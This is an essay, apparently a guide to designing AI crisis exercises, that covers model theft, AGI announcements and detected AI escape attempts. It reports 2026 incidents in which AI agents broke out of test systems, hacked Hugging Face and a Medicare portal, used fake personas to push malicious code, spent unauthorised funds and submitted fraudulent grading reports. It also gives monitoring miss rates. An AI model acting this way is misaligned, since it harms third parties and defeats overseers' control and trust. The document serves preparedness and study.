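A thief that can only run the stolen model is still dangerous. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advises governments to prepare for attackers who use AI to plan and carry out cyber operations. Agent-2 is a little worse at hacking than the best humans, but its owner can run thousands of copies at once. In the second row of the table, the rival has five months to use the stolen model this way before its own models catch up.

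For a loss-of-control exercise, the most useful consequence of the theft is that pausing the AI could now lose the company its lead. With a six-month lead, the company could suspend its AI for a month to investigate some worrying behaviour and still be five months ahead. After the theft, a rival working at full pace would catch up during the same pause. A good follow-up inject would therefore show players the worrying behaviour soon after they learn about the theft.

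Stating the gap in months can also mislead players if AI is speeding up research. In the story, Agent-2 triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, so the company makes three months' worth of progress in one. The designer should tell players how many months separate the leader from the thief, and also what the leader can do that the thief can't.

### Before play, during play, or discovered during play

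If the theft has already happened when play begins, as in the AI Futures exercise, players can go straight to retaliation, negotiation or racing, but they can't try to prevent the theft.

A theft during play affects players more, because they lose an advantage they have been relying on. But if the theft succeeds in turn 2 whatever they do, a team that spent turn 1 protecting the weights will conclude that security is a waste of money. A fixed outcome is fine in a story like *AI 2027*, where the US president adds security requirements to a defence contract and spies take the weights anyway, but it frustrates players in a game.

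Designers can avoid this by leaving the decision to whoever plays the thief. In the story, Chinese leaders expect to get perhaps one chance to steal the weights. They can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk the company improving its defences first. An exercise could give the China team a single attempt, with odds of success that fall as the American players spend more on security. The theft may then never happen, so this only works if the exercise is still worthwhile without it.

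Another solution is to put the theft in the ground truth and make its discovery the inject. The spies copied the weights a month before play begins, and nobody has noticed. If a player orders an audit of outgoing traffic in turn 1, the audit finds the theft. Otherwise, the company's monitoring system detects it in turn 2, by which time the rival has had longer to use the copy. Players have no reason to feel cheated, because they couldn't have prevented the theft, and those who look for trouble early get more time to respond. This is probably the best option for a two-hour session.

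### What real accusations can add

The most prominent accusations of 2026 concern a different kind of copying called distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. On 8 September, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and CISA in an advisory about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese AI companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory accepts that distillation is also a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. MeriTalk reports that the alleged campaigns go back to at least late 2024 and extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, over millions of interactions with models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

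Distillation needs a different inject from a theft of weights. Distillation doesn't happen on a single date, because the rival improves gradually. Players also don't need to work out whether the rival can run the resulting model, because it is the rival's own. The evidence is in customer records. Players could close suspicious accounts, but this would also cut off some honest customers.

The accusations are a good model for writing about attribution, because a designer could copy their sequence of a firm statement about who did it, a weaker one about who approved it, and a denial. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named the companies but said only that the Chinese government was likely aware. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns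 to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already named several of the firms. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

Evidence about how well companies protect their weights is much thinner. *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025, assumes that in early 2026 its fictional company can stop only low-priority attacks from capable hacking groups, which is the second of five security levels on a RAND scale. It also assumes that protection against determined states is a long way off. Because these are forecasts, a designer can use them as assumptions but shouldn't present them to players as findings.

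Most theft scenarios also leave out a suspect that recent events have made plausible, a rival's AI agents acting without instructions. According to Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out*, OpenAI described in September 2026 how its own agents had gone rogue, infiltrated a competitor and covered their tracks. That summary doesn't mention stolen weights, but the incident gives investigators in an exercise good reason to ask whether a rival's agents took the model on their own. If they did, the theft is itself a sign that the rival is losing control of its AI.

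### Two Moonshots

An announcement affects the race by changing what people believe, even if nothing else changes. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, gives players two claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. In turn 1, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading US company asks the government for direct support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims is AGI.

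Players had to start by judging whether the two claims were true. The first is only implied, because a 12-month programme makes sense only if somebody believes that AGI is 12 months away. The second is explicit, but it comes from a company that wants something.

The players' advice then depended on what they believed AGI would do. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. They also gave more weight to options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

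Players also discussed what was holding the companies back. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some of their ideas involved giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Sharing that data would look much riskier in an exercise about theft, because it could be stolen too. Running a model theft and a capability announcement together would force players to weigh the benefits of helping a company against the risk that its security would fail.

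The disagreement in Two Moonshots is harder to resolve than the one about the culprit in Robot Insurgency. Investigators may eventually identify an attacker, but more investigation may not establish whether a system is AGI. Smith and colleagues point out that some definitions require human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others emphasise how quickly a system could become superhuman. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND researchers Mitre and Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable".

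### Writing the claim and the truth separately

A designer therefore shouldn't write "the company has AGI" in the ground truth, because staff couldn't use it to answer a single practical question. It is better to write down what the system can do, what the company believes and what the company says. Here are three versions of the truth behind the same announcement, "We have achieved AGI and need the government's help":

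| What the system can do | What the company believes | What a two-week outside test finds |
|---|---|---|
| It does the work of the company's research staff for weeks without help | It has built AGI | The system performs as described |
| It beats experts on short tasks but loses its way on long ones | It has built AGI | Excellent results up to a day's work, poor ones beyond that |
| It saw the test questions during training and is no better than rival models | The score looks suspicious, but the company needs money | Scores collapse on new questions |

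In the second case, the company is honestly wrong, and in the third it is hiding something. A player who interviews the chief executive may well notice the difference, but only if the person playing the chief executive knows which case applies.

Separate entries also make checking worthwhile for players. If a group asks for an outside test, the staff already know what it will find and that it will take two weeks, and the group has to decide what to do in the meantime. The organisers can change the truth between runs while keeping the announcement identical, to see whether groups that order a test give better advice than groups that act at once. After the session, the facilitator can distinguish a group that believed a false claim for good reasons from one that never questioned it.

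The script should also specify how players learn of a claim. In his summary of Two Moonshots, Girven writes that China "announces" the programme, whereas in the report by Predd and colleagues, US intelligence discovers the decision. Governments make public announcements for an audience, so players who hear one should ask whether China is bluffing. Players who learn of a secret decision through intelligence should ask how reliable the source is, and they can keep quiet about what they know.

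A rival's announcement can also conceal a theft. If the thief in the earlier example presents the stolen model as its own work, players will hear that a country six months behind has caught up through its own research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a related complaint in April 2026, according to Axios. He said distillation lets foreign developers release models that only appear to match American ones, at a fraction of the cost. Whether a rival invented, stole or imitated its new model should affect how quickly players expect the next one, so designers have to record which it was in the ground truth.

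### How quickly these scripts go out of date

RAND sets its games in a near future much like the present, so the background stays current without revision, but the written events have to be updated. The economic games that Shenk, Girven and colleagues analysed were held over more than a year. If a script for the first game had named a date 12 months ahead, the last group would have played a crisis set in the past.

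Two Moonshots shows that a scripted claim can lose its effect even when its date moves. When RAND published its results in October 2025, a company's claim to have reached AGI was striking. In September 2026, OpenAI released Astra, a model it claims is close to AGI, as a commercial product. Players today have already seen an announcement much like the one in turn 2, and it probably didn't disrupt most of their routines. They may treat the fictional claim as marketing and end up discussing company publicity.

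The $200 billion figure is also dated. *AI 2027* gives its fictional American company computing hardware worth that much in 2026, so a player who knows the story might consider the Chinese programme rather modest. In the story, China starts merging its AI research into a single group in mid 2026, but the American advisory that September still listed six separate companies. A designer who reuses the theft should therefore decide which company gets the weights and whether it shares them with the others.

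Surprise is probably the first part of a scenario to become outdated. In October 2025, Girven said RAND would also publish a report on a scenario called Cyber Surprise. His post gives no details, but the title suggests a cyber capability or attack that officials didn't expect. In June 2026, intelligence agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI might overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026). A designer using such a scenario now should assume the officials in it have read the warning, and ask what they did about it.

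Model names, prices and test scores can be out of date within weeks, but a lead measured in months can still be used when the scenario's dates change. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes its leading American company as about a month ahead of its competitors and the main Chinese company as more than six months behind. A designer can keep those gaps and replace everything else.

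Designers can also tie a script to a dated source. Shamir and colleagues based their exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, so anyone reusing them can see which judgements to check when a new edition appears. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran an exercise for members of Congress set in summer 2027. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that the organisers trained an AI agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations to play China. Such an agent also needs updating, because without new material it will keep playing China as its training data describes it.

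If organisers keep the old text and add a dated note when a scenario needs updating, they can tell which version each group played. *AI 2027* does this. A note from July 2025 pushes the median forecast for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half, and another from December corrects a graph, but the story is unchanged.

The simplest precaution is to record when each inject was written and what would make it out of date. The note for turn 2 of Two Moonshots might have read: "Written October 2025. Assumes that no leading company has said publicly that it has AGI or is close to it. Rewrite if one does." Under that note, the inject would have needed rewriting in September 2026. The new version could keep the company's request for help but replace the bare claim about AGI with something players haven't heard before, such as an unreleased model that has run the company's research for a month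 while the human staff struggled to follow its work.

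## Designing a detected escape attempt or a warning-shot incident

A designer will find it harder to explain why and how an AI system would try to escape its owner's control than to explain the motives of a thief or a rival company. But the players don't see the AI's reasons or methods. They see an alert, two experts who disagree, or an email from a journalist, so the designer mainly has to decide what arrives, when, and from whom. The same is true of a warning-shot incident, in which an AI failure does survivable harm and could alert people to a larger danger.

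Designers used to have to imagine these messages. Since the summer of 2026 they have had real ones to copy.

### What responders saw in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of the best-known case. In May, AI agents in OpenAI's research systems began reaching the internet from test computers that were supposed to be isolated. They also left messages for one another. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who led the later response didn't understand what it meant. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff blocked the route they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and let testing resume.

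By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, connected the two events on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was much quicker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. An agent in a cybersecurity test had offered malicious code to a real software project and invented people to argue for it. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

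The third case took months to come out. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for public tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

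| Incident | AI activity | Organisation running the AI noticed | Public learned whose AI it was | Known direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in from 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | Agents obtained passwords and limited private data |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | None found |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Agent read non-public files; no personal information believed lost |

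These cases are slower and less dramatic than most scripts. In Robot Insurgency, the attack kills 26 people and the players learn who did it a week later. In the Medicare case, the agent hurt nobody, and the public didn't hear about the incident for 97 days.

The delay was typical of OpenAI's record. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access, and another spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it.

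This record is a good guide to what the first days of an incident look like to responders, but designers shouldn't use it to forecast how much harm a future incident could do. It contains only the incidents that somebody found, so an AI system that hid well would not be in it. Many of the incidents also happened in tests with the usual safeguards switched off.

### What kind of escape attempt it is

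The designer first has to decide whether somebody catches the attempt before or after it succeeds. If the alert comes before, players decide what to shut down, what evidence to keep and whether to tell anyone about a near miss. They may also relax because the system hasn't escaped. If it comes after, they have to find out where the system has been and warn people who may not want to hear it.

The Hugging Face case suggests a third option. Between 5 and 8 July, OpenAI's staff had dealt with an outage and believed they could carry on. In an exercise, the players could fix a routine fault in turn 1 and learn in turn 2 that it was a side effect of something they never looked for. To be fair to the players, the ground truth needs to include a clue they could have found in turn 1, such as the note a colleague wrote in May.

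The designer also has to choose between one alert and several. With a single alert, the exercise depends entirely on how players interpret it. Several weak signs, each sent to a different player, test whether players talk to one another. Using several signs is closer to what happened at OpenAI, where one team had seen the early signs and another ran the response.

A realistic scenario can also leave out some signs entirely. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the monitoring missed 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time. It caught the other 12 in some runs and missed them in others. A player who says "we'd have heard by now" therefore has a weak argument, and the facilitator should be ready to say how good the monitoring is if someone asks.

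Finally, designers have to specify in the ground truth whether the event is a real attempt, a malfunction or the work of an intruder. Real cases don't always fit one of these. AISI insists that its incident was not an escape, because it had given the agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. Claude was told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection live. Neither AISI's agents nor Claude had to break containment to reach the internet, but both did things to outsiders that nobody had approved.

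A designer can record both what barrier the system faced and what it did beyond its permissions. Players who ask whether it escaped can then get a useful answer even if the system faced no barrier.

### A sequence of three injects

Suppose the players run an imaginary AI company. In the ground truth, one of its research agents has been using a server at a small software firm without permission since 3 June. It was trying to finish a task that has no solution. It has not damaged anything or copied its own weights. Play begins on 12 June.

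| Inject | Recipient | What arrives | Decision it forces | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First alert | Duty security lead | "Data is leaving the research network for a server that isn't on the approved list. Source: an AI agent's account. Needs review." | Suspend this agent, suspend every copy of the model, or keep watching | Play begins |
| 2. Conflicting readings | Chief executive | The head of safety blames the agent, the head of infrastructure blames a network setting, and a security consultant suspects an intruder | Whether to widen the shutdown and warn others before anyone knows the cause | A player asks for an explanation, or minute 30 if nobody has |
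| 3. Outside disclosure | Head of communications | The software firm announces a break-in, and a journalist asks whether the company's AI did it | Whether to admit a possible link before confirming it | Minute 60, if the company hasn't contacted the firm |

If the company has already contacted the firm by minute 60, the firm instead tells the head of communications that it will publish in an hour and asks what it should write.

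The first alert should look routine. At both OpenAI and AISI, the alert came from general security monitoring and concerned unusual account use or network traffic, and neither alert needed to mention an AI trying to escape. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review and doesn't establish that the agent did anything wrong. The inject copies that wording because an alert headed "escape attempt" would take the first decision away from the players.

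Each option also needs a drawback. The designer might rule that suspending every copy of the model will ruin a three-week training run. Watching for another hour will give investigators better evidence but leave the agent active. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Designers can give players this rule and see if they follow it under pressure, or leave it out and see how long they wait before acting.

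For the second inject, each expert needs a true fact to rely on. The head of safety has found a line in the agent's written reasoning about whether it is allowed to use the server. The head of infrastructure knows that somebody changed a network setting on 1 June. The consultant has found an employee's password for sale online. Only the first fact explains the incident, but the players can't know that yet.

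The readings should also lead to different actions, or arguing over them won't affect the response. If the agent is at fault, other copies of the model may do the same, so the company should suspend them all. If a setting was wrong, the company should close the connection and check for others like it. If there was an intruder, the company should change passwords and call the police, and shutting down the AI might destroy evidence.

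Experts disagreed about the real incidents. Transformer called the Hugging Face incident "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that it showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. In Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), the law professor Deven Desai argues that AI agents don't go rogue. In his view, companies that fail to specify what software may do shouldn't be surprised when it tries everything. *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what OpenAI told it, but argues that misalignment was always going to work that way.

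Desai and his opponents largely agree about what the agents did. Much of their disagreement is about what to call the event and whom to blame. Giving players that debate as inject 2 would be a mistake, since they could happily spend an hour on it without deciding anything. It belongs later, when they have to explain the incident to a minister.

Players will ask for evidence about the incident, so staff need to have it ready. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what helps investigators: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The designer can decide how long each takes to get. For example, the logs might take ten minutes, while a list of everything the agent's tools could reach might take until the next day.

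Even complete logs may not show what the model believed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So the person playing the head of safety can honestly say, "We've read its reasoning and we still don't know what it believed."

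The players will also want to know whether there are other cases. The facilitator should delay the answer, because a real company could not rule out other cases within five minutes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of past tests and found three incidents. It had missed a batch containing a fourth incident, from January, which it identified only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

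If players hand this search to an AI, the ground truth should include how reliable that AI is. In the latest of the 19 cases Forlini describes, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

The third inject puts the company under pressure from outside. In July, events happened in the opposite order from the table, with Hugging Face announcing its break-in three days before OpenAI's alert. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it. A harder version of the exercise would therefore start with a news item about a break-in at a firm the players have never heard of. The alert would follow 20 minutes later, and observers would record how long it took a player to ask whether the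 two were related.

### The same alert as a false alarm

The false-alarm version uses the same first inject, word for word, but the ground truth is different. The agent is following instructions to store its results with a new backup supplier. An engineer arranged this on 10 June but forgot to add the supplier's server to the approved list.

The second inject can also stay almost the same. An agent might well write a line asking whether it may use a server that isn't on the list, somebody did change a network setting, and employees' passwords often turn up online. The three experts are just as sincere, but they are all wrong.

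The third inject has to change, because no firm has suffered a break-in. At minute 60, an employee leaks a picture of the alert, and the journalist asks whether one of the company's AI systems has escaped. Players who have cleared up the mistake must decide how much to explain, while the others must answer without knowing whether a system has escaped.

The two versions should differ in the answer to a question that a sensible player might ask. Here the question is "Who owns that server?", and the answer takes 20 minutes in both versions. In one, the owner is a backup supplier with a signed contract, and in the other it is a software firm that has never dealt with the company.

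A group that suspends the agent at minute 10 has acted reasonably in both versions, so organisers shouldn't mark it down for stopping a harmless backup. The false alarm is mainly useful because somebody then has to sign off on a restart as safe, which is uncomfortable. Most scripts never reach that decision because the danger in them is real. OpenAI evidently saw a need to settle the question, since its revised plan covers who can approve a restart as well as who can stop a run.

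Organisers with more time could run the false alarm first and then the real attempt with the same group. If the players respond more slowly to the second alert, they have learned to distrust the monitor, and a real security team could easily do the same.

### Why players guess the answer

Unless a loss-of-control exercise has a false-alarm version, participants can tell from the invitation that the alert in the scenario is real. They wouldn't expect organizers to gather a dozen people for a problem that an engineer could fix by updating a list.

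As an invented example, suppose a company's monitor raises 200 alerts of the highest severity in a year, and one of them is a real escape attempt. A duty officer who gets one of these alerts should start by assuming a 0.5% chance that it is real. If an expert then sends a report that is four times as likely after a real attempt as after a false alarm, the officer's estimate should rise to about 2%. That is worrying, but a false alarm is still far more likely. A player in a loss-of-control exercise expects a real attempt, so they start at almost 100% and stay there whatever the report contains.

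Such a player may look decisive, suspending everything in the first minute and ringing the government in the third, but the organisers learn very little about what a real officer would do at four in the morning with 199 false alarms in mind.

If organisers toss a coin to choose the version and tell the players, the players start at 50%, and the same report takes them to 80%. They are still much too suspicious, but they now have a reason to ask who owns the server. Telling them is also more honest than pretending the session is about something else. The coin toss should come after the briefing materials are final, or the organisers may reveal the answer by accident.

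A neutral title also helps. "A security incident at an AI company" is true of both versions and leaves open the possibility of an intruder. Such a title may attract fewer experts on loss of control, which could be a problem if the organisers need them to attend.

Timing can also reveal what is coming. If a two-hour session seems to be over after 40 minutes, players will assume that the agent is about to do something terrible. Both versions should therefore take the same time, which is another reason to write the restart decision and the leak in full.

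### Seeing the incident from outside the company

Government players would hear about the alert only second-hand, perhaps from an intelligence source who had misunderstood it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation, built an exercise on this situation and ran it in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) briefly describes the exercise.

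The participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments including China's. They began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a leading AI company. They later learned of signs of foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. The teams had to work out how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate and what the law allowed.

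The word "possible" was important in that scenario because it left the report in doubt. The CIA can't suspend an agent on a company's network, so it must first decide whether to believe the report, and then whether to ask the company, which would reveal what the CIA knows. When signs of foreign interference appear, there is another way the original report could be wrong, since a foreign service might have caused the incident or planted the story.

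The organisers did less to avoid priming. The title was "Responding to Crisis Scenarios around AI Risks and the Future of Conflict", and participants first went through the institute's research on malicious use, system failures and cybersecurity. This at least gave them several explanations to consider, though probably not a broken monitor. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies.

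Adding complications also makes it harder to tell which one changed a team's mind. Designers who want to study how officials handle the ambiguous report should hold back the news about China until the teams have written down their first advice.

Drawing on the 2026 incidents would make the opening easier to write. In Canberra, the first official notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Facilitators could open a government exercise with that email, addressed to the wrong team, and time how long it takes to reach anyone who can act on it. Information Age's documents also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The prospect of that announcement would be a good second inject, because it sets a deadline that nobody in government controls.

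### How bad, how visible and whose fault

A warning shot needs different design choices, because players are responding to harm that has already happened and deciding what it means. The first choice is how severe to make the incident. If it kills hundreds of people, every player will agree that something must change, and the exercise becomes one about emergency response. If an agent has read some statistics files, half the players may think nothing needs to change. The less severe incident is better for finding out what people would take as a warning.

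The designer should record both the harm that occurred and the harm that nearly did. AISI found no real-world harm from its July test, but it also reported that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it. A volunteer who reviews code for a software project rejected a malicious change. An exercise could keep that incident the same and vary only how close the reviewer came to approving the change, to see whether players respond to the outcome or to the risk.

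*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists ways in which AI crises differ, including whether the harm is tangible, whether anyone intended it, and whether a person approved the decisive action. For loss-of-control scenarios, it varies the kind of harm, how widely people have access to the AI, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. It varies intent only for other types of crisis, such as cyberattacks. A warning shot modelled on the events of 2026 should also include intent as a variable, because commentators argued about it most.

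Visibility means who knows about the incident and when they find out. Nobody has a choice about disclosure after a public disaster, but if only the company knows, its players have to decide whom to tell, and the law may not require them to tell anyone. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. Players in an exercise with an American and a European office of the same company would face this difference within the first hour.

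Designers make attribution too easy more often than any other part of the incident. They name the model, the company and the cause in one bulletin, but the causes of the 2026 incidents were still in dispute months later. AISI blamed what happened in its July test on the agent's persistence, a very hard task that staff had sometimes set up wrongly, open internet access and monitoring that was too general. OpenAI (2026), whose model took two of the 19 actions, stressed the testers' configurations and controls as well as the models' growing ability.

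Separate investigations published by AISI and Anthropic in October both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training, or the newer models could have realised they were in a test. Both a regulator and the players would want to know which before allowing a release.

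Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained in Scientific American that people had lumped the incidents together although different things had gone wrong. In all of them, he said, nobody was monitoring the tests properly. A designer can test whether players also lump incidents together by giving them three in a row with different causes and seeing whether they propose one remedy for all three.

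### Leaving the reaction open

It is better to script a warning shot without scripting the response to it, such as an emergency session of parliament, marches or a treaty. The most interesting thing the exercise could explore is whether anybody treats the incident as a warning, and it can't explore that if the script has already supplied the alarm.

Reactions in 2026 were uneven. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". It paused some training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. In Washington, two members of Congress wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and one said the company had refused to answer. Axios quotes President Trump's reassurance that people will "always have something to stop them".

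Australia reacted far more strongly to a smaller event. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Even so, he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

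The type of victim and the delay in disclosure might explain this difference, which the size of the harm does not. The victim was a government, and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports Albanese's complaint that the company took too long to reveal the incident. With so few cases, this is only a guess, but an exercise could test it by keeping the harm the same and changing the victim or the delay.

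People can also react strongly to a warning shot and draw a lesson the designer didn't intend. Someone who agrees with Desai would want companies held liable for careless testing, while someone who agrees with Transformer would want limits on the models themselves. A script in which "the public demands action" hides the choice between these responses.

If the exercise has players for the government and the press, the designer should write only the incident and the first news report, and let those players decide how to react. Otherwise, the facilitator can draw one of several prepared reactions: a minister announces an inquiry, a minister says that the company has fixed the problem, or a bigger story pushes the incident off the front page by the evening. The last is the hardest on players who were counting on public alarm to get their proposals through, and they should have to plan for it.

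## Whether scripted events show players' judgement or the designer's assumptions

Suppose ten groups play the AI company from the previous section, and eight of them suspend every copy of the model after the first alert. Defenders of scripts would point out that all ten groups got the same alert at the same minute, so the two that kept the model running judged the same facts differently. Critics would reply that the designer had already made the most important decision by having an AI agent misbehave and a monitor notice. Matlin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in wargames: games with fixed rules and limited moves are easy to repeat and evaluate, while open-ended ones are better for exploring uncertainty and revealing assumptions.

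This debate goes back to at least 1964. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes how Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones exchanged drafts that year debating the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games. Levine worried that players would come to see a plausible scenario as a probable one. Schelling compared the designer to someone who hides a face in a picture and then can't judge how hard it is to find. The same applies to injects, because only players who don't know the answer can show how obvious a clue is.

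Both sides have a point, but about different claims. The chance that an alert occurs and the company suspends the model is the chance of the alert multiplied by the chance of suspension given the alert. A script sets the first number to 100%. Eight of the ten groups then suspended the model, which gives a rough estimate of 80% for the second number, for groups like these. The chance of both is 4% if the real chance of such an alert in a given year is 5%, and 40% if it is 50%. We can't learn from the exercise which of those alert rates is closer to the truth.

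A fixed event also cannot show whether the players' own choices would have led to it. A company that spent its first turn on containment might never have received the alert. An exercise that fixes only the starting conditions can explore this, although those conditions may still determine much of the outcome, as the two AI Futures sessions with opposite endings suggest.

### Experiments that change one written element

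Researchers can test how much a written element matters by changing it for some groups and keeping everything else the same. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) described a crisis game designed so that researchers could change a key variable and run it again. For a long time, though, researchers didn't have enough players for such comparisons.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly varied two facts in the briefing: whether the team had a cyber exploit that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and whether the neighbour had such an exploit against the team. Every team played scenario 1, an uprising and land grab.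 Some teams stopped there, and the rest went on to scenario 2, a full invasion.

| What the briefing gave the team | Put nuclear forces on alert in scenario 1 | Used nuclear weapons in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, having the exploit did more to encourage nuclear use than having the vulnerability, apparently because it made teams overconfident. Many scholars had expected the opposite, since vulnerable teams might strike before losing control of their weapons. A single scripted game in which every team had both the exploit and the vulnerability could not have separated the two effects.

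The result on nuclear use is fairly strong. If all 115 teams had played scenario 2 in four equal groups, the percentages would mean that about nine teams used nuclear weapons. The real number is probably lower, because some groups stopped after scenario 1, but every team that used them had the exploit. Even if only seven teams used them, the chance that all seven had the exploit would be 1 in 128 if it made no difference, the same as seven heads in a row. The evidence for a difference in alerts is much weaker. With about 29 teams in each group, the gap between 41% and 28% is about four teams, which could easily be luck.

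In scenario 2, a little over 30% of the teams without the exploit included one in their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues had not set out to test this, but it revealed an assumption that came from the players rather than the script. It also blurred the comparison, because a team that believes it has an exploit is no longer a proper control. Many plans also discussed the importance of a port that appeared only in the briefing booklet, where it was not highlighted. Designers who add such details for colour may steer players unintentionally.

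The study can't show whether restraint works. Most teams in scenario 1 relied on diplomacy and sanctions, but the neighbour invaded in scenario 2 whatever they did. There was no opposing team, and the organisers told players that the second scenario did not depend on their earlier actions. The organisers also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, so the 21% is not a forecast of how often a government with a cyber weapon would start a nuclear war.

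*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a crisis near Taiwan involving a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the teams were told the weapon was and how well trained its crew was. In the second move, whatever a team had advised, the president had used the weapon and a misfire had caused casualties among Chinese militia at sea. The researchers also randomly varied whether China then wanted to escalate or keep the status quo.

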